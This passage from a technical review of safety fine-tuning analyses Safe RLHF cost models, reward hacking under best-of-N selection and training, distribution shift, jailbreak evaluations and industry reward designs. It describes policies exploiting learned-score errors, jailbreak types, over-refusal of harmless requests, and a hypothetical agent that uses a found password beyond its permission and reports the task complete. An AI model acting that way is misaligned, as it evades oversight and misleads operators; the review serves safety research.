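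That is enough to keep safe responses below zero under two conditions. The scores must be free to take any value, and no comparison may rank a safe response as more harmful than an unsafe one. BeaverTails' annotation rules require the second condition. The argument looks at the slope of the loss, which measures how strongly each term pushes a cost up or down:

1. Take the safe response with the highest cost, $c$, and suppose that $c$ is zero or more.
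2. In each pair that includes this response, its label pushes the cost down with strength $\sigma(c)$, which is at least ½.
3. The ranking pushes the cost up only if the other response is less harmful. That response must also be safe, so its cost $c'$ is no higher than $c$, and the upward push, $\sigma(c' - c)$, is at most ½.
4. The downward push therefore matches or beats the upward push in every pair. They balance everywhere only if all the responses are safe and have a cost of exactly zero, and in that case lowering the cost of the least harmful one reduces the loss.

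No set of scores with a safe response at or above zero can therefore minimise the loss.

The researchers' five-response example reaches the opposite result by counting differently. It fixes the cost of a very safe response at −0.9 and compares a second safe response with it ten times, while counting the second response's label five times. The pushes then balance at a cost of about 0.1, just on the unsafe side. But among five responses, those two form only one pair, and the second response belongs to only four. Suppose it is the most harmful of the five and the other four all have a cost of −0.9. The printed loss has four upward pushes and four downward ones, which balance when

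$$4\,\sigma(c) = 4\,\sigma(-0.9 - c), \qquad \text{so } c = -0.45$$

The fours cancel, so the answer would be the same with 50 responses. If training counted the label only once, the cost would settle at about 0.70. The criticism would therefore apply to a program that counts labels once per response, but not to the printed loss.

A second numerical example in the paper reports a loss of 12.2 for a cost model that already scores a safe and an unsafe response correctly. The example treats the safe response as the one that should have the higher cost, the reverse of Dai and colleagues' definition. With the roles corrected, the loss is about 0.44.

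Safe responses can still get positive costs in practice, because correcting the network's score for one response also changes its scores for similar ones, and because annotators sometimes contradict themselves. Collecting more responses per prompt wouldn't by itself make these errors worse.

### How selection magnifies a small error

Even if a cost model wrongly passes only a few harmful responses, such responses may make up a larger share of a system's output once it starts choosing responses for their reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a simple case. A language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, a learned safety filter removes those it rates unsafe, and the system returns the remaining response with the highest reward. "Safety hacking" here means that the returned response is unsafe even though it passed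 the filter.

They divide the problem into contamination, which is the unsafe share of the responses that pass, and amplification, which is the extra chance of an unsafe response that choosing by reward creates. Amplification depends on which responses get the very highest rewards. Let $\Psi_A$ be the probability that a single sampled response is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above some level $t$, and let $\Psi_B$ be the same probability for an unsafe response. The system certainly returns an unsafe response if at least one unsafe response scores above $t$ and no safe one does, so

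$$P(\text{safety hacking}) \;\ge\; (1-\Psi_A)^N - (1-\Psi_A-\Psi_B)^N$$

In the worst case, some unsafe responses score higher than any safe one. Setting $t$ at the highest safe score then makes $\Psi_A$ zero and reduces the bound to $1-(1-\Psi_B)^N$. The table gives this bound for unsafe tails of 1 per cent and 0.35 per cent. The second figure is the share of harmful responses that went undetected in the base-rate example.

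| Responses sampled | Unsafe tail of 1% | Unsafe tail of 0.35% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 30% |
| 500 | 99% | 83% |

Improving the filter delays this result but doesn't prevent it. If unsafe responses that pass the filter always outscore safe ones, halving their number means the system reaches the same failure rate after sampling about twice as many responses. Wachi and colleagues prove that the failure rate can approach 100 per cent even when the average errors of the filter and the reward model are arbitrarily small.

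Their simulation shows how much the rate of unsafe responses depends on the reward model. Of all responses, 39 per cent are safe and pass the filter, 1 per cent are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. Safe responses have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones that pass have 0.2, but random errors in the learned reward are five times as large for the unsafe ones. The system returns an unsafe response 2.3 per cent of the time at $N = 1$ and 99.96 per cent of the time at $N = 8{,}192$. With the same filter but equally small reward errors for both groups, the rate falls to zero by $N = 32$.

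The effect was much milder in real language models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests and sampled 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, then used the reward model from the first round of Safe RLHF to rank and select from the remaining responses. A separate classifier, developed for HarmBench, classified each selected response as harmful or not.

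| | Sampling 1 | Sampling 256, Safe RLHF's reward model | Sampling 256, Skywork's reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe response returned | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Because no safe response passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Because an unsafe response outscored the safe ones | – | 11.7% | 5.3% |

With more samples, the system almost always had a safe response available, yet it returned an unsafe one more often. Ratings by GPT-5-mini, which gave credit only to responses that were both safe and useful, fell as $N$ grew, although the learned reward kept rising. This is over-optimisation, made worse because the safety check also failed. With another filter, Google's ShieldGemma, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 12.1 to 14.8 per cent.

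With Skywork's reward model, the failure rate went down instead of up, although the filter and the candidate responses were the same and only the ranking changed. A plausible reason is that Safe RLHF's reward model learned from annotators who were told to ignore harm, so it was not trained to score a complete harmful answer below a cautious one. General-purpose reward models usually learn from overall preferences, which include some dislike of harm. If this explanation is right, decoupled preference modelling removes a safeguard, because the reward model no longer penalises harmful answers that the cost model misses. Wachi and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they compared only two reward models.

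### From choosing responses to training a policy

Wachi and colleagues' results are for a fixed filter applied to independent samples when a model answers. Safe RLHF instead subtracts a weighted cost during training, so their percentages don't transfer directly. The same mechanism still applies, because training also makes high-reward responses more likely, and the strength of the KL penalty, β, has a similar effect to the number of samples.

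Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time and safe answers otherwise. The cost model wrongly gives the harmful answer a cost of −1, the same as the safe ones, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher than them. Under the formula for the ideal policy, training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With β = 1, the trained model gives the harmful answer 2.7 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the value in Safe RLHF, the figure is 99.6 per cent. Raising λ doesn't help in this formula, because the cost model gives both kinds of answer the same cost. In Safe RLHF's implementation, where the KL penalty grows with λ, a λ of 1 would bring the figure down to 60 per cent.

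Training may also exploit errors that filtering wouldn't. A filter only checks whether a response passes a threshold, but a cost penalty rewards the policy for every further drop in the cost score. The policy can therefore drift towards text that the cost model scores too low, as well as text that the reward model scores too high. Wachi and colleagues suggest that search methods that repeatedly steer towards high scores may amplify errors more than independent sampling does, though their theory doesn't cover such methods.

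Safe RLHF's early stopping and repeated annotation work against this drift. If a cost-model error had made a harmful answer common, that answer would have appeared in the next round's data, with a label that could correct the error.

### Training the cost model on labels alone

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes dropping the rankings and training the cost model only to predict safety labels. The researchers compared cost models directly and also tested the effect on a policy. When they kept Safe RLHF's multiplier and changed only the cost model, human evaluators rated 75.3 per cent of responses to the researchers' own prompts as safe, up from 64.0 per cent. The share that were both safe and helpful rose from 59.2 to 65.6 per cent. Replacing the multiplier with the fixed penalty as well brought a larger gain.

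These results also suggest that the false alarms may not have mattered much in training. The Safe RLHF policy's safe responses were also helpful 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the policy trained on labels alone. If the cost model had severely penalised harmless answers, the Safe RLHF policy should have become too cautious to be helpful.

Dai and colleagues had found the opposite when they tested a safety classifier as the cost. The two experiments differ in more than the use of rankings. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* started its classifier from a chat version of Llama 2 that had already undergone safety training, and used examples written to separate harmful meaning from alarming words. Dai and colleagues started from an older model without safety training. Better data or a better starting network could explain the newer result. To find out, researchers would need to train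 both kinds of cost model from the same network on the same responses, then fine-tune a policy with each.

The researchers acknowledge that their labels don't capture severity and suggest adding severity scales, which would restore some of the information the rankings supplied. Their cost model also lets some harmful responses through. Of the responses it passed, 9.2 per cent of those from the Safe RLHF policy and 6.2 per cent of those from their own policy were unsafe, and selecting among the passed responses could raise these shares considerably.

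### Several cost models, and training that allows for uncertainty

Another approach is to estimate where the scores are unreliable. Banerjee and colleagues measure uncertainty by the spread of scores across their ten reward models. This spread should be more informative for costs than for rewards, because safety labels give all cost models the same zero point. If some models give a response a positive cost and others a negative one, they differ on whether it is safe.

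Suppose five cost models score a response −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2. The average is −0.4, which counts as safe. A cautious developer could add one standard deviation, about 1.8, and treat the cost as 1.4, which counts as unsafe. This would catch some harmful responses that a single model passes, but it would also raise more false alarms, and the base-rate example already has more than six false alarms for every correct flag. Using several models also takes more memory. Ten cost models of the size used in Safe RLHF would need about 140 gigabytes for their parameters.

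The larger weakness is that the models share their training data. If annotators consistently overlooked one kind of harm, all ten models will give it a low cost and the spread will be small. The spread can therefore reveal errors that come from chance in training, but not errors that come from the labels.

During training, Banerjee and colleagues make the KL penalty larger for responses whose reward estimates vary more, so the policy moves away from the reference model mainly where the estimates are reliable. In a simulation with three options, the worst option had the least certain estimate. Training without accounting for uncertainty produced a policy worse than the starting one in 39 per cent of 1,000 runs, compared with 0.15 per cent when training accounted for it. The method reduces the risk of a bad outcome, but can also achieve a lower reward when the estimates are accurate.

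The researchers then trained 80 ordinary and 80 uncertainty-aware policies for each of several combinations of language model and reward model. The uncertainty-aware policies' rewards varied less from run to run. None of these experiments measured harm. For the smallest language model, GPT-2, the researchers used another reward model's score as the true reward. For the others, they had a language model give a range of scores for the text's aesthetic value and treated the midpoint as the true reward.

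Developers would need to change the method before using it for costs. Staying close to the reference model is cautious only if that model is safe. Alpaca-7B gave harmful responses about half the time, so a larger penalty on moving away from it would have preserved the responses that Safe RLHF was meant to remove. For harm, raising the estimated cost when the estimate is uncertain is safer, as in the example with five scores.

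### Limiting how far selection can go

Wachi and colleagues' own remedy leaves the filter as it is and restricts how strongly the system may favour high rewards. Let $\pi_{\text{pass}}$ be the distribution of responses that pass the filter, before any choice by reward. They measure how far the final distribution π departs from it with

$$C = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{pass}}(y)}$$

If the system picks at random from all the responses that pass, $C$ is 1. If it picks at random from the half with the highest rewards, $C$ is 2, and from the top hundredth, 100. When a share κ of the passing responses is unsafe, the chance of returning an unsafe one satisfies

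$$P(\text{unsafe}) \;\le\; \kappa + \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

With κ at 1 per cent and $C$ at 2, the chance is at most about 11 per cent, however many responses the system samples. Without such a limit, it could approach 100 per cent.

Wachi and colleagues apply the limit by giving each passing response a probability of being chosen that rises with its reward, and by penalising the concentration of probability on a few responses. In the simulation where ordinary selection failed almost every time, this method kept the rate of unsafe responses between 1.5 and 2.4 per cent at every sample size. With a much weaker penalty, the rate rose to 15 per cent.

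The limit can't remove unsafe responses that have passed the filter, and it reduces the influence of good rankings as well as bad ones. With Skywork's reward model, which tended to rank safe responses highest, the restricted method returned unsafe responses 8.7 per cent of the time at 256 samples, compared with 6.8 per cent for ordinary selection. The KL penalty in Safe RLHF has a similar role and the same drawback. A stronger penalty protects against errors in both scores, but keeps the policy closer to a reference model that may be unsafe.

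A developer therefore needs to know whether selection is making the errors worse. Labelling a random sample of passing responses is an inefficient way to find out. In the base-rate example, 0.4 per cent of passing responses are harmful, so annotators would have to label about 730 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If selection had raised the rate to 13.4 per cent, as in Wachi and colleagues' experiment, they would have the same chance after labelling about 21 of the responses that the system chose.

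## What happens when deployment differs from the annotated data?

A cost model learns from the judgements that a few dozen people made about one collection of prompts and responses. After release, the fine-tuned language model receives different prompts and writes different responses, and its users may judge harm differently from the annotators. Researchers call these differences distribution shifts. The KL penalty and new annotation help with some kinds of shift more than others, so it is useful to distinguish four kinds.

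| What changes | Example | Does the KL penalty help? | Does fresh annotation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A new way of disguising a harmful request | Little, because training applies it only to the training prompts | Yes, if annotators see similar prompts |
| Responses | The trained policy writes text that the reference model rarely produced | Partly, by keeping the policy near the reference model | Yes, if the responses come from the current policy |
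| Setting | Long conversations, other languages, tools | Little | Only if annotators judge examples from that setting |
| Norms | People come to see a kind of advice as harmful | No, because it favours the older behaviour | Yes, but old labels may need replacing |

Concern about distribution shift predates Safe RLHF. *MetaRM* (2024) cites a 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as showing that distribution shift can make a reward model less credible. According to *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), the observation that a reward model becomes inaccurate as the policy's responses change dates to 2019.

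### Why low error on annotated data doesn't limit harm

Suppose the reference model gives a certain harmful response once in every thousand answers. The cost model scores this response at −3 when its true cost is 5, but scores everything else correctly. The cost model then matches 99.9 per cent of the safety labels on the reference model's responses. But if training makes the harmful response half of the policy's output, the measured cost stays low. A small advantage in reward can cause this shift when the KL penalty is weak, as in the earlier example of a harmful answer that the cost model misses.

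The error on annotated data does limit the error on the policy's responses, but only in combination with how far the policy has moved. Let $e(y)$ be the size of the cost model's error on response $y$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] \;\le\; \sqrt{C \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}, \qquad C = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

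The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how far the policy departs from the reference model. Wachi and colleagues limit the same measure, but they take it from the responses that pass a filter instead of from the reference model. In the example, the average squared error on the reference model's responses is 64/1,000, or 0.064, and $C$ is about 250, so the bound is 4. The policy's actual average error is also 4, because half of its responses have an error of 8. An error of 4 is enough to make an average cost of 1 look like −3.

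A reward or cost model's accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor guide to the result of training with it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning applies a reward model only to the training prompts and the current policy's outputs, so accuracy on other text may mislead. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. Both papers concern reward models, but the same reasoning applies to cost models. Fluri and colleagues' *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) concludes that low training error does not guarantee low regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result.

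### How far the KL penalty helps

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving towards rare responses, but it grows slowly as those responses get rarer. In both rows below, the policy gives one particular response half the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model.

| Reference model's probability for the response | KL divergence | Penalty at β = 0.1 | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 0.28 | 250 |
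| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.2 | 0.62 | 250,000 |

Making the response a thousand times rarer roughly doubles the penalty but multiplies $C$ by a thousand. If the average squared error on the reference model's responses stays the same, the bound on the policy's error grows about 32 times.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation when the annotated data cover the possible responses poorly. (A different group proposed one-shot dualisation.) *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also links smaller KL penalties to more reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in a learned score.

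Huang and colleagues propose a penalty that grows with $C$, and add it to direct preference optimisation by changing one line of the method. With enough comparisons, the resulting policy should do about as well as any policy that the data cover well, and never much worse than the reference model. Without such a penalty, a similar guarantee requires data that cover every policy training might reach. The new guarantee assumes the Bradley–Terry model, and they prove that a guarantee of this kind is impossible when no single score can explain the preferences. They tested the method on summarisation, not safety. In safety fine-tuning, a guarantee of doing not much worse than the reference model is of little use if that model is unsafe.

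Another approach lowers a score when it is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives how large the reduction should be. If the uncertainty about a reward follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the cautious reward is

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

A weak KL penalty requires a larger reduction because it lets the policy move further towards overrated responses. If only the cost is uncertain, applying the same formula to the combined score raises the estimated cost by $\lambda\sigma^2/2\beta$. In the earlier example with five cost models, the average cost is −0.4 and the variance is 3.3. With λ at 1, the adjustment raises the cost to about 1.3 when β is 1 and to about 16 when β is 0.1. At the lower β, training would avoid almost any response on which the cost models disagree.

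Errors in the cost model may matter more than errors in the reward model. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) analyses constrained fine-tuning from a fixed set of comparisons. For a given level of coverage, the shortfall from reward errors shrinks with the square of those errors, while the shortfall from errors in the constrained score shrinks only in proportion to them. Cutting both errors to a tenth would reduce the first shortfall to a hundredth and the second to a tenth. This may be because misjudging the average cost by a small amount ε has the same effect as setting the threshold wrong by ε, which changes the best achievable value by about λε. A developer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from extra harm labels than from extra helpfulness comparisons.

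For much more capable systems, the reference model itself may be the weak point. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study a reference model that predicts what a trusted person would do. An uncertain predictor has to give some probability to many actions, including bad ones, so the KL penalty for choosing a bad one is small. They prove that the penalty becomes unreliable for an idealised predictor and an advanced agent. They acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the failure precisely, but they found evidence in a fine-tuned language model that the result is plausibly relevant in practice.

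### Fresh annotation in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues repeated the annotation each round to account for the policy's new responses. Once the policy could handle most of the safety prompts from public datasets, they attacked it themselves to find new prompts.

The researchers sort their successful attacks into four types. In the first, the policy mixed a refusal with harmful information. In the other three, the attacker asked it to play a role, to argue for the benefits of something harmful, or to either produce fixed wording or follow a harmful instruction hidden among others. The researchers attribute these three to language models' tendency to follow instructions.

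Annotation still lagged behind training, because the policy kept changing during a round while the cost model stayed fixed until the next one. The researchers also sampled responses differently for annotation and for reinforcement learning. For annotation, they used several temperatures between 0.001 and 1.2 (a higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random) and excluded the least likely tokens, which made up the bottom 5 per cent of the probability. During reinforcement learning, they used a temperature of 1.2 and removed this cut-off. The policy therefore produced some kinds of text that annotators were unlikely to have seen.

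The drop in the cost model's accuracy on safety labels after the first round had no counterpart in its ranking of pairs.

| Round | Safety labels matched | Harm comparisons ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95.62% | 74.47% |
| Second | 84.54% | 76.07% |
| Third | 85.88% | 74.17% |

Harder data would explain the drop. An early policy that either complied or refused produced easy cases for the cost model, while a later policy that added a harmful detail to a refusal produced borderline ones. The researchers also added prompts from their attacks, choosing ones that had caused trouble.

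However, several other things changed at the same time. After the first round, Dai and colleagues added a penalty on large scores, which pulls costs towards zero, where a small error can turn a safe verdict into an unsafe one. Unsafe examples also became rarer, and annotators may have disagreed more about the new responses. The steady ranking accuracy is another reason for caution, since we might expect harder text to lower it too.

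The figures also don't measure how poorly an old cost model performs on new responses, because each round had its own newly trained cost model. To measure that, researchers would need to test every round's cost model on every round's labelled responses. If all three models did well on the first round's data and worse on the later data, the later data would be harder. If the first model did much worse on later responses than the later models did, distribution shift would be the likelier cause.

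### Fresh responses without new human judgements

Developers can also have a learned model judge the new responses, which costs less than hiring annotators but takes far more computing than training on stored comparisons. In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit for models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared ordinary DPO, which uses the stored comparisons throughout, with an online version in which the current policy writes new responses in every pass through the data and a 7-billion-parameter reward model ranks them.

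Deng and colleagues also tested a compromise that requires less sampling. They sample responses once, then adjust how strongly training relies on each comparison as the policy changes. A small classifier makes this adjustment using the policy's internal activity at the end of each response. The table gives the average share of harmful responses on three collections of harmful prompts, as measured by two safety classifiers.

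| Starting model | Stored comparisons | Fresh responses | Responses sampled once, with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.7% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 25.7% | 22.6% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.8% | 4.8% | 7.2% |

(The last figure is the mean of the six published rates. The paper's own average is 5.9 per cent, which doesn't match them.)

Training on fresh responses cut the share of harmful responses by a third on Llama 2 7B and by more than half on Qwen, but it helped much less on the 13-billion-parameter model. For the two smaller models, online training took 688 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, compared with 2 times for ordinary DPO and 2.1 times for the compromise.

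These gains required no new human judgements, since the reward model was also trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Scoring the current policy's responses helped even with a reward model trained only on the old data. But such a model can't correct a kind of harm that it doesn't detect. The harm rates also don't measure helpfulness, so a model that refused every request would have had a rate of zero. The two judges often disagreed, and on one collection, one rated 13.5 per cent of the online Llama 2 7B model's responses harmful and the other 38.9 per cent.

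Other methods update the reward model itself. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* adapts it to the current policy's responses during reinforcement learning and reports faster training and better results on XSTest. *MetaRM* adapts a reward model to responses from a shifted distribution without labelling them. Both extend existing labels to new text, so they work best when harm in the new text resembles harm in the labelled text.

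### Unfamiliar prompts

Training on more prompts helps with new prompts from the same source. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the gap between performance on training prompts and on new prompts has an upper bound proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training prompts, so four times as many prompts halve the bound. The bound holds only if the training prompts cover the features that matter, and people who write jailbreaks like those in JailbreakBench look for features that training left out.

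*Certifiable Safe RLHF* compared policies on 120 jailbreak prompts held out of training. The Safe RLHF policy gave 98 unsafe responses (82 per cent), and the researchers' own policy gave 14 (12 per cent). The gap is too large to be due to chance. However, the researchers scored the responses with the cost model they had used to train their own policy, so the test would miss any errors in the cost model that the policy had learned to exploit. The prompts also came from the same collection as the cost model's training data, so they may have been similar in style.

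The difference appeared smaller in human judgements. Evaluators compared the two policies' responses to 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks, and found the researchers' policy less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. This comparison measures preferences rather than the number of unsafe responses, and most of its prompts were different, so it doesn't contradict the jailbreak result. It supports the claim that the researchers' policy was safer, but not that it was seven times safer. The researchers acknowledge that new kinds of jailbreak may defeat their model.

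Robust optimisation is meant to prepare a model for a shift by minimising the worst average loss over a range of similar datasets, rather than the average loss on the training data alone. In the common version, each example's weight is proportional to $e^{\text{loss}/T}$, where $T$ sets how cautious the training is. With $T$ at 1, an example with a loss of 3 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a loss of 1. This helps if the difficult examples resemble future ones, but it can also magnify the effect of labelling mistakes, because mislabelled examples tend to have high losses.

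To reduce that risk, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, also weight each example by how closely its responses resemble human-preferred ones. They tested the method on data that mixed existing responses with new ones from a language model. Judged by GPT-4o, the method raised the win rate against the datasets' preferred responses by 0.7 to 11.2 percentage points in 11 of 12 comparisons and lowered it by 1.5 points in the other. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, robust optimisation without the extra weights lowered one training method's win rate from 72.8 to 65.0 per cent, whereas adding the weights raised it to 84.0 per cent.

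These experiments measured preference rather than harm, but a developer could apply the same idea to a cost model by giving more weight to the harm comparisons it gets wrong. Reweighting only changes how much existing examples count, so it cannot add a type of attack that is missing from the training data.

### Long conversations, other languages and tools

Dai and colleagues trained on single exchanges and capped the text at 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words of English. They list longer conversations as future work. In a conversation, a user can divide a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts whose answers would each have a cost below zero. A cost model given only the latest exchange would miss the danger, while one given the whole conversation would have to score text much longer than any it was trained on.

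The annotators also had to be highly proficient in English. A developer who deploys the model in another language can't assume that the cost model detects the same threat in that language, or a threat that depends on local law. Testing this would require annotators who know both the language and the local law.

When a language model can use tools, the cost model has to judge actions as well as text. Suppose a company lets an AI agent edit a test copy of its customer database. The agent finds a password for the live database, uses it to finish the job and reports that the task is complete. A cost model trained on text answers would not score the report as harmful. Even the command that changed the live database might be identical to one that the agent had permission to run on the test copy. The harm depends on where the agent acted and what the company had authorised, neither of which Safe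 RLHF's annotators judged.

Safe reinforcement learning, the field that supplied Safe RLHF's constraint, does define costs for actions. Its standard formula adds up a cost for every step:

$$J_C = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting situation. The discount γ sets the weight given to later costs. Safe RLHF treats each token as a step and assigns the whole learned cost to the last token. For an agent, annotators would have to judge individual actions, using a record of the agent's permissions and of what each action did.

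Two problems with scoring single responses would become worse in tasks with many actions. If 49 routine actions each had a cost of −3 and one destructive action had a cost of 20, the undiscounted total would be −127, so the routine actions would more than offset the cost of the destructive one. Counting only positive costs, as Peng and colleagues do for responses, would avoid this. False alarms would also accumulate. A cost model that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless actions would flag at least one action in 92 per cent of harmless 50-step tasks, if its errors were independent.

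### When views of harm change

People's judgements of the same prompts and responses can change over time. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) lists drifting preferences among the reasons a fine-tuned model may do badly after release. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes a similar mismatch, in which a policy learns from one population's preferences and is systematically misaligned with those of its actual users.

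Separate annotation lets a developer update the harm labels alone, but adding a few new labels to the old ones may not change what the cost model classifies as safe. Suppose annotators once called a certain kind of medical advice safe and now call it unsafe, and there are three old labels for every new one. A cost model that fits these labels gives the advice a 25 per cent chance of being unsafe. This corresponds to a cost of $\ln(0.25/0.75)$, or about −1.1, which still counts as safe. The cost rises above zero only when the new labels outnumber the old ones or the developer gives them more weight.

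The statistical test proposed by Chittepu and colleagues wouldn't reveal the change, because it uses the old cost model's scores. A developer could detect it by asking current annotators to relabel a fixed sample of old responses every few months. Since the text stays the same, new prompts or a new policy can't explain a difference in the labels. Individual labels would probably still vary, since BeaverTails' annotators disagreed on about 18 per cent of safety labels within one project. The developer should therefore look for a change in the share of responses that annotators call unsafe in each category of harm.

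## What do large developers use, and how does it compare?

Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba have published training methods that score helpfulness and safety separately. They all combine the scores by simpler rules than Safe RLHF's limit on average cost. These rules can favour quite different replies when a request is neither clearly harmless nor clearly dangerous.

### Switching between two reward models

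For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons between pairs of responses. Annotators followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For safety, they concentrated on adversarial prompts and also recorded which responses were safe. Meta then trained two reward models, reasoning that a single model would have to tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as pick the better response. The table shows how often each model agreed with the annotators' choices.

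| | Safety comparisons | Helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reward model | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness reward model | 62.8% | 63.2% |

Specialising helped much more on helpfulness than on safety, where the gap between the two models was under two points. But Meta trained both models on mixed data. About half of the helpfulness model's data came from the safety set and public datasets. The safety model's data included 10 per cent helpfulness comparisons because this improved its accuracy on pairs of safe responses. That fits Tanwar and Atanasova's finding that reward models trained on harm comparisons alone tend to favour refusals.

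During reinforcement learning with PPO, each response receives only one of the two scores:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt has a risk tag or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the responses that scored below the 0.15 cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55 per cent of all unsafe responses. The unsafe responses it missed would be scored for helpfulness alone if their prompts had no tag.

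*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a switch without this second check. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by an earlier language model, and a safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, each response labeled safe or unsafe. Each general query belongs to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and only that dataset's model scores the response. The safety model therefore never scores a response to a query from the helpfulness dataset, even if the response is harmful.

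Because the models were separate, DeepSeek could have the helpfulness model score only the final summary and the safety model score both the summary and the reasoning before it. To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning.

The two models can also differ in size. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) builds its helpfulness model on Llama 3 70B and its safety model on Llama 3 8B.

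### Adding rules to a helpfulness score

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a weighted sum developed at OpenAI. They start with a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, none of which involve unsafe requests. A language model then checks each response against short statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language", and estimates the probability that each is true. The total reward is

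$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpfulness}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is a probability from these checks and $w_i$ is its weight.

The researchers write a policy that ranks kinds of response, generate examples of each kind, and fit the weights to these examples so that better responses score at least 1 point higher than worse ones. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a good refusal 0.5 and a harmful answer 2.0. The rules must then give the refusal at least 2.5 points more than the harmful answer. This addresses the main weakness of fixed weighting, that enough helpfulness can offset harm, but only for responses like those in the examples.

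Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. Members of the research team judged the responses to 353 prompts, 283 of which called for an answer and 70 for a refusal.

| Training | Responses free of disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness data plus human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
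| Helpfulness data plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The version trained on human safety comparisons used a single reward model. In its first run, it refused every harmless request in the evaluation set, although safety data made up only 1 per cent of the training data for the reward model. Annotators had included a low-ranked refusal for only a third of the harmless prompts, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers discovered the imbalance only after fine-tuning the policy, and the table shows results with corrected data.

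The comparison in the table doesn't isolate the effect of separate scores, because the rules also replaced most of the human judgements with a language model's. That model has to be capable, since the average accuracy of the checks was 93.6 per cent with the largest model and 43.8 per cent with the smallest.

The weights matter too. When Mu and colleagues set them by hand, the policies generally refused more harmless requests than policies trained with fitted weights, though some were safer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which adds separate rewards for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness, found that putting most of the weight on one of them made training unstable and lowered the final scores.

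### Capping the score, or returning to one signal

Alibaba's Qwen team tested training on a safety score alone in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on harmful prompts. One version was rewarded with 1 for a safe response and 0 otherwise. A second version used a helpfulness score, capped at −10 for unsafe responses and −5 for refusals. The table gives results on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, with the model's reasoning mode off.

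| Training reward | Refusals | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.9% | 64.7% | 47.5% |
| Safety only | 96.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Safety and helpfulness | 5.3% | 98.1% | 86.5% |

If the refusal rate covers the whole test set, the safety-only model must have refused at least 64 per cent of the harmless prompts. Training on the combined reward avoided this but made safety harder to measure. The two judges almost agree on a model that refuses everything, but differ by nearly 12 points on one that tries to answer harmful requests safely, where they have to decide how much detail is too much.

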